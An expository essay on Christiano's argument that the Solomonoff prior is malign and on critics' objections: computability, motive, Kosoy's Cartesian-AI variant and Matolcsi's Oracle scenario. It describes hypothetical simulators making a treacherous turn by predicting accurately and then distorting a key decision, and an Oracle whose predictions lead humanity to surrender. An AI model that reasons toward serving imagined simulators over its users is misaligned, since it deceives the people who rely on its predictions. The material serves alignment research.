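# Objections that distant civilizations would not bother to influence Solomonoff inductors

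## The argument and its premise about motive

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It uses the universal prior (often called the Solomonoff prior), a probability distribution over strings of bits that favours the strings short computer programs can print. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued that inhabitants of other universes could manipulate this distribution. Some short programs compute whole universes, and some of those universes may have inhabitants. The inhabitants could work out that their own behaviour affects the universal prior, and some of them would use that fact to steer anyone who uses the prior to make decisions. Critics have disputed nearly every step. Much of the dispute is about whether civilizations would have a motive to do this when they have no other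 connection to the people they would be steering.

### How the universal prior predicts

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define the universal probability of a bit string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p that make a chosen universal computer U print x, with or without more output after it. (A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can. To avoid counting one program many times, the sum leaves out programs with useless bits on the end.) There is a simple way to picture this. Feed U an endless run of coin flips in place of a program. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024, and any particular 11-bit program with half that. M(x) is the chance that the output of this blind procedure begins with x.

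A Solomonoff inductor predicts the next bit by discarding every program that disagrees with the data so far and calculating the odds from the weights of the remaining programs. After 0101, for instance, it compares M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose only two programs matter, a 10-bit program that prints 01 repeatedly and a 13-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the first has 8 times the weight because it is 3 bits shorter, so the inductor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. A 0 would rule out the longer program, while a 1 would rule out the shorter one and leave the inductor expecting 1s forever.

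The method has a strong guarantee on its total error. For any sequence that some program can compute, Rathmanner and Hutter add up, over all time, the probability that the inductor fails to assign to the bit that actually comes next. The total never exceeds K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the whole sequence. The predictions therefore converge on the truth, and quickly if the sequence is simple. But the theorem limits only the amount of error, not where it occurs. A sequence whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long allows as many as 693 confident mistakes, and they could include the few predictions on which something important depends.

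No computer can calculate M exactly, and its values depend on the choice of U. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues from these two facts against using the prior as a foundation for science. The dependence on U also matters to Christiano's argument, because a universe that takes few bits to describe on one machine may take many on another. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so two versions of the prior differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be very large.

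Only length reduces a program's weight, however long the program runs. An instruction to repeat something 10^100 times is shorter than an instruction to repeat it some unremarkable 40-digit number of times, so the program that does vastly more work can have the greater weight. The sum therefore includes programs that simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, has rules that fit in a handful of bytes and can still produce very rich behaviour. Mark Xu, whose *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is the fullest exposition of Christiano's case, tried to estimate how long a program for a universe of this kind would be. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced the Game of Life in anything from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads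 to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads bits out, arrives at about 16 bytes, and thinks anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The 8 bytes are the weakest part of the estimate, because they assume that a pattern inside an 8-by-8 square would be enough, and Xu has no example of such a pattern.

### Christiano's argument, step by step

Christiano begins with an AI system that collects bits from a camera, conditions the universal prior on them, and uses the predictions for economically significant decisions. Ideally, the inductor would rank the intended model first, which predicts the bits by modelling their real source. This model has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out Earth, the camera, and the way the camera turns light into bits. The laws may be short, but the rest is not, because nothing in physics distinguishes that camera from countless other places. A rival program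 that generates the same bits in some other way could therefore be shorter.

Christiano worries about a rival program that describes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate this one. Such a program is indirect, but the shortest way to produce a result often is. Xu imagines a programming language in which every letter has to appear ten times in a row. For almost any task, the shortest program in that language would use a few clumsy characters to call an ordinary interpreter, then do the work in ordinary code. A simple universe with clever inhabitants could serve the same purpose as the interpreter.

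Christiano thinks that if a large, simple, lawful universe runs for long enough, agents with preferences will probably appear somewhere in it and spread until they control most of it. He calls them consequentialists; this report calls them simulators. Over perhaps a billion years, they learn their physics completely, including the initial conditions. They then consider the formal languages in which those laws could be written and notice that their universe has a very short description in some of them.

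The simulators then ask what rule, or output channel, might turn a program that computes their universe into a string of bits. In the Game of Life, the channel might be the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon could write whatever they liked into that program's output. This channel is too complex to have much weight, so simulators would look for simpler ones. In a cellular automaton that starts from a single live cell, the position of that cell is an obvious candidate. Simulators can also send the same message through many channels at once, and where two channels conflict, they can choose between them at random in proportion to how probable each is. Since weight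 falls exponentially with program length, Christiano expects that controlling a few small regions would be enough.

In Christiano's argument, the simulators choose their message by searching other universes for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision. They pick one of these targets at random, with higher probability for those they care about more, work out what data it would receive, and send that data. If they sent their own history instead, it would not match anyone's camera data.

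Christiano measures the weight of such hypotheses in bits. A condition that holds with probability 1 in 2^n cuts a hypothesis's weight by the same factor as n extra bits of program, so it counts as an n-bit penalty. If one civilization in a thousand adopts a certain strategy, the hypothesis "simulators who adopt it" has a penalty about 10 bits larger than the hypothesis "simulators". Picking out one spot among a quadrillion equally plausible ones adds about 50 bits.

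The simulators' main advantage is what Christiano calls the anthropic update. The only streams worth imitating are those that feed important decisions made with a version of the prior in which the simulators' own universe has a short description, because their message has little effect elsewhere. By spreading their guesses over this small set, they give each stream in it far more probability than they would by guessing among all streams in all universes. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these figures multiply the simulators' predictive power by between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. The intended model gets no such gain unless its own code somehow specifies "a stream that matters to someone who uses this prior". Christiano thinks this would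 take more bits than simulators do, but Cohen disagrees.

Christiano adds a piece of mathematics. Let q be the distribution of all the streams that feed important decisions made with the prior. Averaged over those streams, no predictor can score better than q itself, where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Simulators who imitate q will therefore, on average, gain weight as the data come in. The result holds only on average. On any single stream x, a program that models x exactly does better than q, and the intended model is such a program. Leaving aside noise, which everyone has to guess alike, the simulators come out ahead when

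w · q(x) > 2^(−K)

where w is their starting weight, q(x) the chance that they choose to imitate x, and K the length of the intended model. Christiano finds it plausible that w exceeds one in a million or one in a billion, which is to say a cost of 20 or 30 bits, and calls that an absurdly high number for something so strange. On that basis Christiano concludes that simulators are probably the largest single part of the prior wherever anyone uses it for a decision that matters.

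The last step is the treacherous turn, in which the simulators predict accurately until the inductor trusts them, then distort a prediction that a decision depends on. The inductor gives them less weight once the data contradict them, but by then the decision may be irreversible. Xu suggests they would wait for a decision such as which program to write and run next, since the answer they want could bring them into existence in the target's universe.

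The simulators' program contains no instruction to mislead. It specifies some physics and an output channel, and the plan to mislead develops inside the simulated universe, among creatures who have reasoned their way to it. This weakens the objection that a program which predicts well and then misleads must be longer than one which just predicts well, as the 13-bit program in the example above was when it used three extra bits to change course. The number of extra bits the simulators' plan requires depends on how many of those creatures would choose it.

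### The motive premise

Much of the argument concerns ability. Simple universes have to produce life that lasts long enough to learn its universe's laws. That life must also control some simple channel and have enough computing power to find out what goes on elsewhere. The motive premise is a separate claim that a non-negligible share of the simulators who could do all this would choose to.

Christiano defends the premise about motive by appealing to our own civilization, which humans can study from the inside. It is very hard to predict what a civilization will do, but there is some real chance that it will do anything it has a plausible motive to do. Control over decisions in other universes would be useful for almost any purpose, and gaining it might take few resources. Christiano thinks the odds of an attempt are quite a bit better than one in a thousand, but admits that the figure depends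 on big-picture disagreements that are unlikely to be settled soon. In a later clarification, Christiano added that a civilization that tried with only 1% probability, and otherwise spent everything on its own affairs, would give up only about 7 bits.

In the inequality above, the motive premise is one factor of w. If a share f of the able simulators try, their reluctance reduces their lead by log2(1/f) bits, and whether that protects the inductor depends on how large the lead was. Against a lead of 40 bits, reluctance alone would have to bring f below about one in a trillion. Against a lead of 5 bits, anything under one in 32 would do. A sceptic about motive therefore needs to show only that f is small enough to cancel the lead, and the existence of some willing simulators does not refute that. Xu compares the argument to an existence claim, in which one simple universe whose inhabitants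 want to influence ours is enough, even if most have no interest. That holds only if the universe's description is still short after adding the bits needed to pick it out from the uninterested ones. Picking out the one interested universe among a thousand indifferent ones with descriptions of the same length takes about 10 bits.

Simulators' motive also depends on whether they think they can influence anyone. Even simulators who badly wanted influence would have no reason to try if they expected to reach nobody, so several objections that seem technical also bear on motive.

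Christiano and Xu remain the argument's main defenders. The index *Malign Prior Arguments* on the forum LessWrong lists ten posts that take up variations on it. In the latest, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), Cole Wyeth describes coming to take the argument more seriously, though still with many reservations. Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that the inductor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, and Wyeth thinks this might make it vulnerable to an attacker.

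Six doubts bear on the motive premise, and they run from what simulators would have to believe to what they would have to want.

1. There may be nobody to influence. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), starts from the fact that the universal prior is uncomputable and asks how simulators could find or simulate anyone who uses it.
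2. A target might not act on the prediction. If the people who run an inductor suspect manipulation, they can ignore its output, and simulators could foresee this.
3. Simulators may not know which of their acts has an effect. Michael Cohen, who wrote a long reply to Christiano, holds that nothing inside a computed universe can tell its inhabitants how their behaviour reaches the output.
4. The return may not justify the effort. X4vier, another pseudonymous critic, argued in 2018 that the search for targets would be expensive and the influence it bought small, because rival simulators with opposed aims would be after the same targets.
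5. Too few civilizations may try. Each condition on the way to a successful manipulation costs bits, and Cohen has put rough numbers on them.
6. Alien minds may not share the ambition. Christiano's evidence about what civilizations want comes from a single example, humanity.

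## Whether there is an inductor to influence

Simulators would want to steer a Solomonoff inductor only if they thought one existed somewhere. nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that the search Christiano describes cannot find one. No program can compute the universal prior, and the simulators live inside a program, so they can neither compute the prior nor simulate anyone who does. At best they could find people who use a computable substitute, but Christiano's argument is about the prior itself.

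### Why no program can be a Solomonoff inductor

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of a proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Given any program that predicts bits, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the program on the bits so far and adding whichever next bit it gives the lower probability (or either bit, if it gives both 50%). This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance. After n bits it has put at least n/2 units of probability on wrong answers, and that total grows forever. A Solomonoff inductor's total on the same sequence stays below K ln 2, by a bound that Rathmanner and Hutter prove. So no program is a Solomonoff inductor.

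A program can still approximate the prior from below. If it runs the first N programs for N steps each and adds up the weights of those that have printed the string x, the total is a lower bound on M(x). The bound rises towards M(x) as N grows, but nobody can tell how large the remaining gap is for any given N.

Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior itself. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that an algorithm can converge on the inductor's predictions in the limit, but isn't guaranteed to get closer at each step, because a prediction is a ratio of two numbers that are both still rising. Suppose the data is again 0101, and the search first finds the 13-bit program that switches to printing 1s, so it predicts a 1 with certainty. Then it finds the 10-bit program that repeats 01, and the probability of a 0 jumps to 8/9. A billion years later, a 7-bit program prints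 0101 and then a 1, and the probability of a 0 drops to 8/73, or about 11%. Someone who had to act before then would have used the wrong prediction and had no warning that it would change.

### What simulators could study instead

nostalgebraist asks what kind of universes the simulators are supposed to be searching. In a universe whose physics allows computations that no program can do, someone might use the real prior, but simulators could not simulate that universe. In a universe with computable physics they could, but the people they found there would be using something else. Only computable universes fit the talk of searching and simulating, so nostalgebraist takes Christiano to mean those, and then follows the simulators as they try to influence whatever people there use.

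One obstacle is time. Simulators can influence a substitute only if it runs the program that computes their own universe. To watch it do so, they have to simulate the target's universe, including the target's computer, which is running a copy of the simulators' universe, which eventually contains the same simulation again. Each level also includes irrelevant galaxies and unrelated programs, so the copy runs far more slowly than the original. Suppose the copy advances one year for every thousand years in the simulators' universe, which is generous. If the simulators start when their universe is 10 billion years old, they must wait 10 trillion years for the copy to reach that age. They can no longer change anything they then see the target's computer read from the copy, because the same events happened in their own universe long ago.

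nostalgebraist admits that there may be ways around this. Simulators might work out what the target will do without waiting for the simulation to get there. Finding the output channel this way looks feasible, since a channel that the target has read once it will probably read again. Choosing what to write is harder, because it means forecasting events in somebody else's world, probably over an extremely long time.

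The slowdown seems to me the weaker half of the objection, because the simulators do not have to simulate themselves. They need only the data that the target receives from its camera. The copy of their universe inside the target's computer matters only through the predictions it contributes, and they plan for these to be accurate until the treacherous turn. They could therefore leave the copy out and assume a predictor that works well. They could not then read their own future message from the simulation, but they would not need to, because they choose the message themselves.

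The other obstacle is that people choose practical procedures. Nobody can weight programs exactly as the universal prior does, and nobody who needs an answer soon would want to, because it means waiting for programs that simulate whole universes. Any method that finishes must ignore programs that run too long. A sensible designer might go further and use something like a speed prior, which lowers a program's weight for running time as well as for length. A universe that has to produce stars, life and a billion years of science before anyone in it sends a message has a short program that takes extremely long to run. If the penalty were one bit for every doubling of running time, a universe that needed 10^100 steps to reach its first message would lose 332 bits, many times the 30 to 40 bits that simulators gain from the anthropic update.

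Together, these obstacles leave simulators unable to deliberately influence either the universal prior or its practical substitutes. They can affect the universal prior, since their universe is one of the programs in the sum, but they cannot reason about it well enough to know what effect they want. They can reason about a practical substitute, but it never gets as far as running their universe, so they have no influence over it. nostalgebraist suspects that this reflects a general difficulty. If one item in a search can model the whole search well enough to steer it, one could simply consult that item and would hardly need the others. Christiano's argument requires that understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less power than using it. nostalgebraist allows that this may be true, but finds no treatment of the argument that shows it.

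### Replies that appeal to approximation

One reply under the post is that the prior can be approximated. A single program converges on it from below, and a machine fed random bits outputs strings with the right probabilities. nostalgebraist answers that an estimate that may be arbitrarily wrong at any finite time, with no known bound on the error, is of little use to anyone who has to make a decision. The random machine is no better for prediction, as the person who proposed it agreed. To predict what follows a string x, one has to wait for samples that begin with x. If the shortest program for x is 1,000 bits long and no other route to x adds much weight, the first such sample takes about 10^301 attempts on average.

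Approximation also makes the target harder to identify. The predictions of all versions of the universal prior, whichever computer is used to define them, almost surely converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the predictions of their computable approximations need not converge, because by Putnam's argument each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and they may differ about which. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives the endless string of 0s probability zero, while another computable predictor may give it probability one. If the data are all 0s, their predictions will differ forever. Simulators who want to influence an approximation of the universal prior therefore have to know which one, and influencing one may have no effect on another.

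A better reply is that people often predict a procedure without running it. Another commenter imagines being one of ten experts whom a government has recruited for advice. An expert can guess what signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, guess where the other nine are weak, and exploit both, without building a copy of the government. A third person objected that the other nine can do the same, so each must reason about everyone at once. That is true of any game in which all players move at the same time, and some people still play such games better than others. Chess programs face a similar regress, since a good move depends on what the opponent thinks the program will do. Some programs treat the deeper layers crudely, even assuming that both sides move at random from some point on, and still play well.

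I think the example shows that the gap nostalgebraist finds hard to imagine could exist. It is weaker evidence that simulators are in the expert's position. The expert knows that the government exists, that it listens to experts, and roughly how it picks them. If nostalgebraist is right about practical substitutes, the simulators know that the target does not listen to anyone like them.

The same commenter defends the idealization by comparing it to worst-case analysis of algorithms, which is very informative about real running times even though real inputs are rarely the worst. When that analysis misleads, it does so for a reason that specialists learn to correct for. Similarly, the commenter argues, one can suppose that simulators approximate the prior well, see what follows, and adjust later.

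nostalgebraist replies that some idealizations fail however small the quantity they leave out. Mathematicians call these singular perturbation problems. In a regular problem, setting a small quantity to zero gives nearly the right answer, and the smaller the quantity, the better the answer. In a singular problem the behaviour at zero differs in kind from the behaviour at any value above zero. Air flowing over a wing is the standard example. A thin layer against the surface moves quite differently from the rest, and a model that leaves the layer out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is.

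nostalgebraist suspects that simulators who approximate the prior are a case of this kind, because the problem refers to itself. If simulators could compute the prior exactly, the prior inside their universe would be the same object as the prior that contains them, and the loop would close after one turn. If they can only approximate it, the version inside is coarser, the simulators it contains use a version coarser still, and so on down. What happens at the top then depends on where the series leads, and nobody has worked that out. Nor can one assume that the errors are as small as one likes, since the thing approximated is uncomputable. The defender of the idealization agreed that this was the crux, and thought the problem probably regular, without much confidence.

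The most mathematical part of the debate concerned reflective oracles, which Christiano has worked on. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, and it avoids paradox by answering at random when no definite answer would be consistent. Suppose simulators ask the oracle which bit they will send and then send the other one. The only consistent answer is a 50% chance of each. One participant inferred that any message sent through the universal prior in this setting would come out as noise. But simulators who want to communicate have no reason to contradict the oracle's prediction. If they have 2^100 possible messages and would still send only 2 of them if everyone expected it, then knowing which 2 settles 99 of the 100 bits. The sceptic replied that when several outcomes are consistent, nothing makes the oracle pick the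 one the simulators prefer. Both agreed that the question needs a formal model, which neither had.

### Users of the real prior

That leaves the universes that nostalgebraist set aside, where physics is uncomputable and someone uses the universal prior itself. Simulators could not simulate such a user, but they could reason about one, much as human mathematicians prove theorems about the prior without computing it. The prior's limit on total prediction error would also protect this user less. As a reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* pointed out, the limit is guaranteed only for data that some program can generate. Once an inductor's predictions affect what it later observes, its data depend on something uncomputable, and the limit may not hold. So a true Solomonoff inductor, if one exists, may be unusually vulnerable. But simulators would have to believe in a universe they could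 never inspect and predict its inhabitants' data bit by bit, well enough to pass for the true source.

Another commenter suggested that the prior's users could include anyone who asks which universe they inhabit. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every computable universe exists, perhaps with simpler ones carrying more weight. If so, anyone asking that question is in effect consulting the universal prior, or some approximation of it. nostalgebraist replied that the simulators would then be users too, since they also want to know where they are. By tampering with the prior, they would spend resources on making it less reliable for beings like themselves, which would be worthwhile only if something separated them from the beings they deceived.

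The commenter suggested that the difference is naivety, since some reasoners might take the prior's output at face value while others look for manipulation first. By the end the two largely agreed that few would tamper, though for different reasons. The commenter thought everyone would know not to trust the prior without examining it, while nostalgebraist thought everyone might be able to trust it. His reason was that tampering takes resources and beings who reason alike would all refrain.

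### Targets that do not run the prior

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues in a review of Xu's essay that the universal prior is not essential to the danger, which faces any sufficiently powerful AI that meets three conditions. The AI must prefer simple explanations. It must reason well enough to work out which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want, which Kosoy calls metacosmology. And it must be Cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions and don't describe a world in which it is one object among others.

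In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), Kosoy illustrates the Cartesian condition with an AI whose camera is covered by a towel, so that every pixel goes black. A physicist would give no credence to the idea that the laws of nature change whenever this happens, since nothing in physics singles out that camera. For a Cartesian AI, this hypothesis takes only a few more bits to describe than the ordinary one, because "all pixels black" is a very short description of its own experience.

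The same feature makes the ordinary-physics explanation longer, because the AI also needs what Kosoy calls bridge rules, the part of Christiano's intended model that picks out the camera and turns light into bits. Simulators with a simple output channel, such as their equivalent of electron spins, need much shorter bridge rules. Kosoy suggests that this might save a hundred bits, which would make the simulation 2^100 (about 10^30) times more likely.

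In the review, Kosoy tells this as a story. Seven wizards summon a being of great intelligence to save their world. It soon masters their physics, then wonders why it woke up as itself rather than as a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The local laws of nature do not explain this, but it could be explained by distant simulators being interested in the being's point of view, so the being sets out to do what it thinks they want.

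This version answers much of nostalgebraist's objection. The being thinks about the simulators' universe without running it, as physicists think about theories they could never simulate in full, so no copy falls behind and no slow program runs out of time. Kosoy expects the problem to arise even for speed priors and neural networks, and an exchange below *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests how. One commenter preferred to reason about a cut-off version of Solomonoff induction, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It keeps a guarantee like the original's, but relative to the best predictor within those limits. Another replied that such a cut-off would usually exclude our own universe as well as the simulators', because both would take far too long to compute. The winning program might then be an efficient reasoner with its own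 prior and possibly its own goals, and it could still be able to think about the universes that the time limit excluded.

Kosoy's review gives an informal picture, not a proof, and leaves the formal analysis for later. Kosoy also proposes a solution, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an AI describes the world from outside and then looks for places where its own code is running. Such an AI would no longer treat its own viewpoint as special, and Kosoy conjectures that it would reach the same conclusions as other observers in its universe. If that is right, a civilization that understood the problem could build predictors that simulators couldn't influence, leaving only carelessly built predictors as targets. Kosoy adds that a Cartesian AI might discover physicalism unaided, which would leave even fewer targets, but worries in the review that the physicalist reasoner inside such an AI could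 have its own aims.

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the universal prior. In its example, humanity has built an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe, and is in a dispute with an alien civilization. Humanity asks the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the decision in ten years if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle takes into account that simulating only an Oracle at a historic moment takes little computation, and that other civilizations may have done it many times. If there are a million simulated Oracles for every real one, an Oracle that cannot tell which it is gives itself one chance in 1,000,001 of being real.

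The Oracle then concludes that the purpose of such simulations is to sway real Oracles. It judges that more civilizations share the aliens' values than humanity's, so the simulators probably favour the aliens and will show a contented President only to Oracles that advise surrender. It therefore predicts that the President will be content if humanity surrenders, and a human government that trusts the Oracle surrenders.

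Matolcsi's argument relies on the number of simulations where Christiano's relies on short programs. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only for an infinite universe, where there are infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the ratio between them is meaningless. The Oracle then needs another way to weight the cases, and the universal prior is one option. Under it, a single simulation can outweigh reality if it is at an easily described location in a simple universe. In a footnote, Matolcsi calls the worries about uncomputability and about life in very simple programs basically irrelevant, because simulators could just as well live in universes like ours and run more simulations, and the Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about them.

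One commenter argued that the Oracle could learn nothing about its simulators' values just from being simulated, since civilizations with almost any values would want influence. Matolcsi replied that a little information is enough to shift the prediction, and that a very capable AI would probably have that much. Another commenter thought the Oracle was simply a bad one, because it would be accurate in simulations but useless in the world of the people who built it. Matolcsi agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an Oracle, and regards the scenario as mostly a thought experiment.

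So there may be something to influence, but the claim about it has changed. Christiano's claim is about a mathematical object, and what simulators actually do affects it because their universe is one of the programs in the sum. Kosoy and Matolcsi describe reasoners who estimate what simulators do. Such a reasoner cannot see into the simulators' universe, so its estimate is the same whether or not a particular civilization actually tries to influence it. nostalgebraist argues in the Tegmark exchange that if the target only thinks about what such beings do in general, no civilization gains by actually doing it. Simulators would then have a motive only if they saw their choice as determining what everyone who reasons like them will do, and so what a good reasoner would expect of them. Some people do think this way about agents with no contact between them. Kosoy describes it to Filan as acausal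 bargaining, in which each side reasons about the other and keeps its half of an unspoken deal. Christiano's version does not require simulators to reason this way.

The share of civilizations willing to try, f, likewise becomes the target's guess at that share. A target that expects one able civilization in a thousand to try will penalize the simulators by about 10 bits, however many actually try. That penalty would be negligible against the hundred bits that Kosoy mentions. Wyeth does not think that simulators start with any drastic advantage, and his list of obstacles includes the doubt that computable universes can reason about one another at all. If the simulators' lead is small, those 10 bits could be decisive.

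## Whether the prediction would be acted on

Suppose that Solomonoff inductors exist somewhere, even though no program can be one, and that simulators can study them. The inductors' predictions change nothing until somebody bases a decision on them. Simulators who expected people to build inductors and ignore the output would have no more reason to influence the predictions than if they expected no inductors to exist.

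A distant civilization's own physics might give it some evidence that somebody is computing a universal prior. In a comment on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen's long reply, Christiano imagines a civilization that discovers that a Turing machine (the standard simple model of a computer) with only 22 states would generate its whole universe. It has simulated vast numbers of other civilizations, and knows that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines. It sees nothing deep or natural about Turing machines, so it suspects that such a short program generates its universe because somebody who uses Turing machines is computing a universal prior. Christiano treats this only as a clue, since some other simple structure could produce the same physics. Even a strong clue would show only that somebody runs the program, not whether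 that person trusts the result.

### Xu's symmetry consideration

Xu gives a reason to think nobody would act on the prediction. Humans have thought about the universal prior, so their reasoning is some evidence of how other civilizations would reason about it. If humans conclude that simulators control the prior and refuse to make decisions with it, other civilizations may well do the same. Then there are no decisions to influence through the prior, and no civilization will spend resources trying.

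As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* acknowledges, this argument fails if the inhabitants of some universes do not notice the danger or cannot coordinate to avoid the prior. Xu's example is a universe whose inhabitants have so much computing power that, as soon as one of them thought of the prior, they might be able to start making decisions with a close approximation to it. On Earth, the warning has come long before anyone can run anything like the full calculation. Where computing power is abundant, people could easily be able to run it before they learn of the danger. Nostalgebraist expects practical users to exclude slow programs, but these people would be the least likely to do so.

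Powerful users may be wary, though. One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* expects the first superintelligent systems to reason with rough heuristics, much as people do, and to reject such strange arguments out of common sense. Later systems might settle on a formal method, but only after much thought, during which they would rediscover every such thought experiment humans have come up with. On this view, the typical advanced user would already know of the danger, and Xu's exception would cover only civilizations that acquire immense computing power without much reflection.

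### Whether abstention is stable

The symmetry consideration undermines itself. If no simulators try to manipulate the prior, it is safe, and people who had been avoiding an excellent predictor have a reason to use it again. Once they do, simulators again have a reason to manipulate the prior.

A small game with invented payoffs illustrates this. A user gains 10 by relying on an honest prior instead of the next best method, and loses 90 by acting on a distorted prediction. The simulators gain 50 from a successful manipulation and lose 1 for each attempt.

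| | Simulators abstain | Simulators try |
|---|---|---|
| User relies on the prior | user +10, simulators 0 | user −90, simulators +49 |
| User avoids the prior | user 0, simulators 0 | user 0, simulators −1 |

If neither side can see what the other does, no cell of the table is stable. When both hold back, the user does better by returning to the prior. The simulators then do better by trying to influence it. Once they try, the user does better by abandoning the prior again, and then the simulators do better by giving up. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which the user relies on the prior 2% of the time and the simulators try 10% of the time. At those rates, the simulators' expected gain from an attempt, 0.02 × 50, equals the resources it uses, and the user's expected gain from relying on the prior, 0.9 × 10, equals the expected loss, 0.1 × 90.

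In this mixture, each side's rate depends only on what the other side stands to gain and lose. If an attempt at manipulation took 5 units of resources instead of 1, simulators would still try 10% of the time, but users would rely on the prior 10% of the time. Making manipulation take more resources would lead users to rely on the prior more often, until manipulation was worthwhile again.

The game also assumes, for simplicity, that every attempt on a trusting user succeeds. In an inductor, the user cares about the probability that simulators control the prediction, which depends on both how many try and their lead over the intended model. With a lead of 30 bits, a factor of about a billion, simulators would control about 10% of the probability even if only one able civilization in ten billion tried. With a smaller lead, more would have to try to reach the same 10%. So if all users were wary,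 and simulators could foresee how wary, the share of able civilizations that tried would settle at about the level that cancels the lead, whatever the lead was.

Complete abstention can also be stable under some conditions. The simplest is that users have a safe method that predicts just as well. The 10 in the table then becomes 0, so users have no reason to return to the prior even if it is honest. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism might be such a method if it works as hoped.

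Users may also keep abstaining if simulators can see what they will do before committing themselves. Christiano's simulators study a target to work out what data it receives, and could also find out whether it acts on the predictions. They would then manipulate the users who rely on the prior and leave the others alone. A user who understood this would know that the prior was safe only for people who were not going to use it. But checking takes resources, and simulators who were confident that nobody used the prior would not check, so users would again be tempted to use it. To remove that temptation, users would have to reason as Xu does and treat their own choice as evidence of what everyone who reasons like them will choose.

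Even that works only if almost everyone is careful. With the invented numbers, if more than 2% of targets rely on the prior whatever happens, simulators will try every time, because the expected gain from those users alone exceeds the resources an attempt uses. The 2% is those resources divided by the value of success. If success meant control of a universe and an attempt used a tiny fraction of one civilization's resources, one unwary user in a billion might be enough. Careful users could still protect themselves by not relying on the prior, but this would no longer discourage simulators.

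Some users might rely on the universal prior even though they know its predictions could be manipulated. Xu describes a desperate measure, suggested by Christiano, in which humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function (a formal statement of goals) and gives it control of the entire future. Few decisions would be more attractive for simulators to influence. In the game, a civilization facing ruin might value avoiding the prior at −100 and acting on a manipulated prediction at −90, so it would still do better by using the prior. Xu adds that if simulators in different universes bargain with one another, the resulting goals might include some fraction of human values.

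### Why they would choose our inductor

Even if some people act on the prior, simulators may have no particular interest in us. X4vier asked in 2018 why any given civilization would care about our inductor more than all the others, even if it considered only inductors used for important decisions in a suitable language. X4vier raised this tentatively and suspected that the anthropic update might already answer it. Cohen makes the related point that different civilizations may choose different sets of targets, in which case those that choose ours are a small part of the total.

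Suppose there are a trillion equally attractive targets. If simulators choose among them at random, each target gets a trillionth of their weight, a penalty of about 40 bits. If each civilization instead concentrates on ten targets, it gives each a tenth of its weight, but only ten civilizations in a trillion pick ours, so our average share is still a trillionth. Concentrating on fewer targets therefore does not lower the penalty on average, which is Cohen's point. Simulators also do not need to prefer us, which answers X4vier. The penalty for not preferring us is already counted in q(x), the chance that simulators imitate our data. Simulators can still outweigh the intended model if that model needs more bits than this to locate the same camera among all the places in the universe.

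Simulators still benefit from limiting themselves to targets worth imitating. In the exchange with Cohen, Christiano adds that if they could not find such targets by sampling simulated civilizations, the search would become a scientific project lasting billions of years.

The number of bits simulators save by this selection depends on two guesses by Xu, 20 to 30 bits for the rarity of a suitable prior and 10 for the rarity of important decisions. Xu introduces the first with "I am not sure" and the second with "perhaps", though Xu thinks it conservative. Christiano's figure of one civilization in a million using Turing machines doesn't independently support the first, because it comes from a story Christiano calls unrealistic. Someone who guessed that one universe in a thousand used a suitable prior and one decision in ten was important would get 13 bits instead of Xu's 30 to 40.

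Xu gives another reason to think that some simulators would care about a particular decision. By the time people use the prior for something important, the data they have given it will contain a lot of information about their situation, including that they use the prior and which version. Xu estimates this information at a megabyte or more, but admits that the reasoning may be backwards. Xu allows at most 1,000 bytes to specify a universe that produces simulators, which leaves about a million bytes to specify one whose inhabitants want to influence that decision. But the intended model can use just as many bytes, so the extra bytes help the simulators only if they can describe the data in fewer bytes than the intended model does.

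A reviewer of Xu's essay thought it left out the two central quantities, the number of simulator civilizations in programs up to a given length and the number of people who make decisions with the prior. If there are far more users of the prior than simulators, the simulators' weight is divided among so many users that each gets little. The reviewer asked for at least a rough numerical estimate, and pointed out that both groups need universes that allow huge computations, so they might live in the same one.

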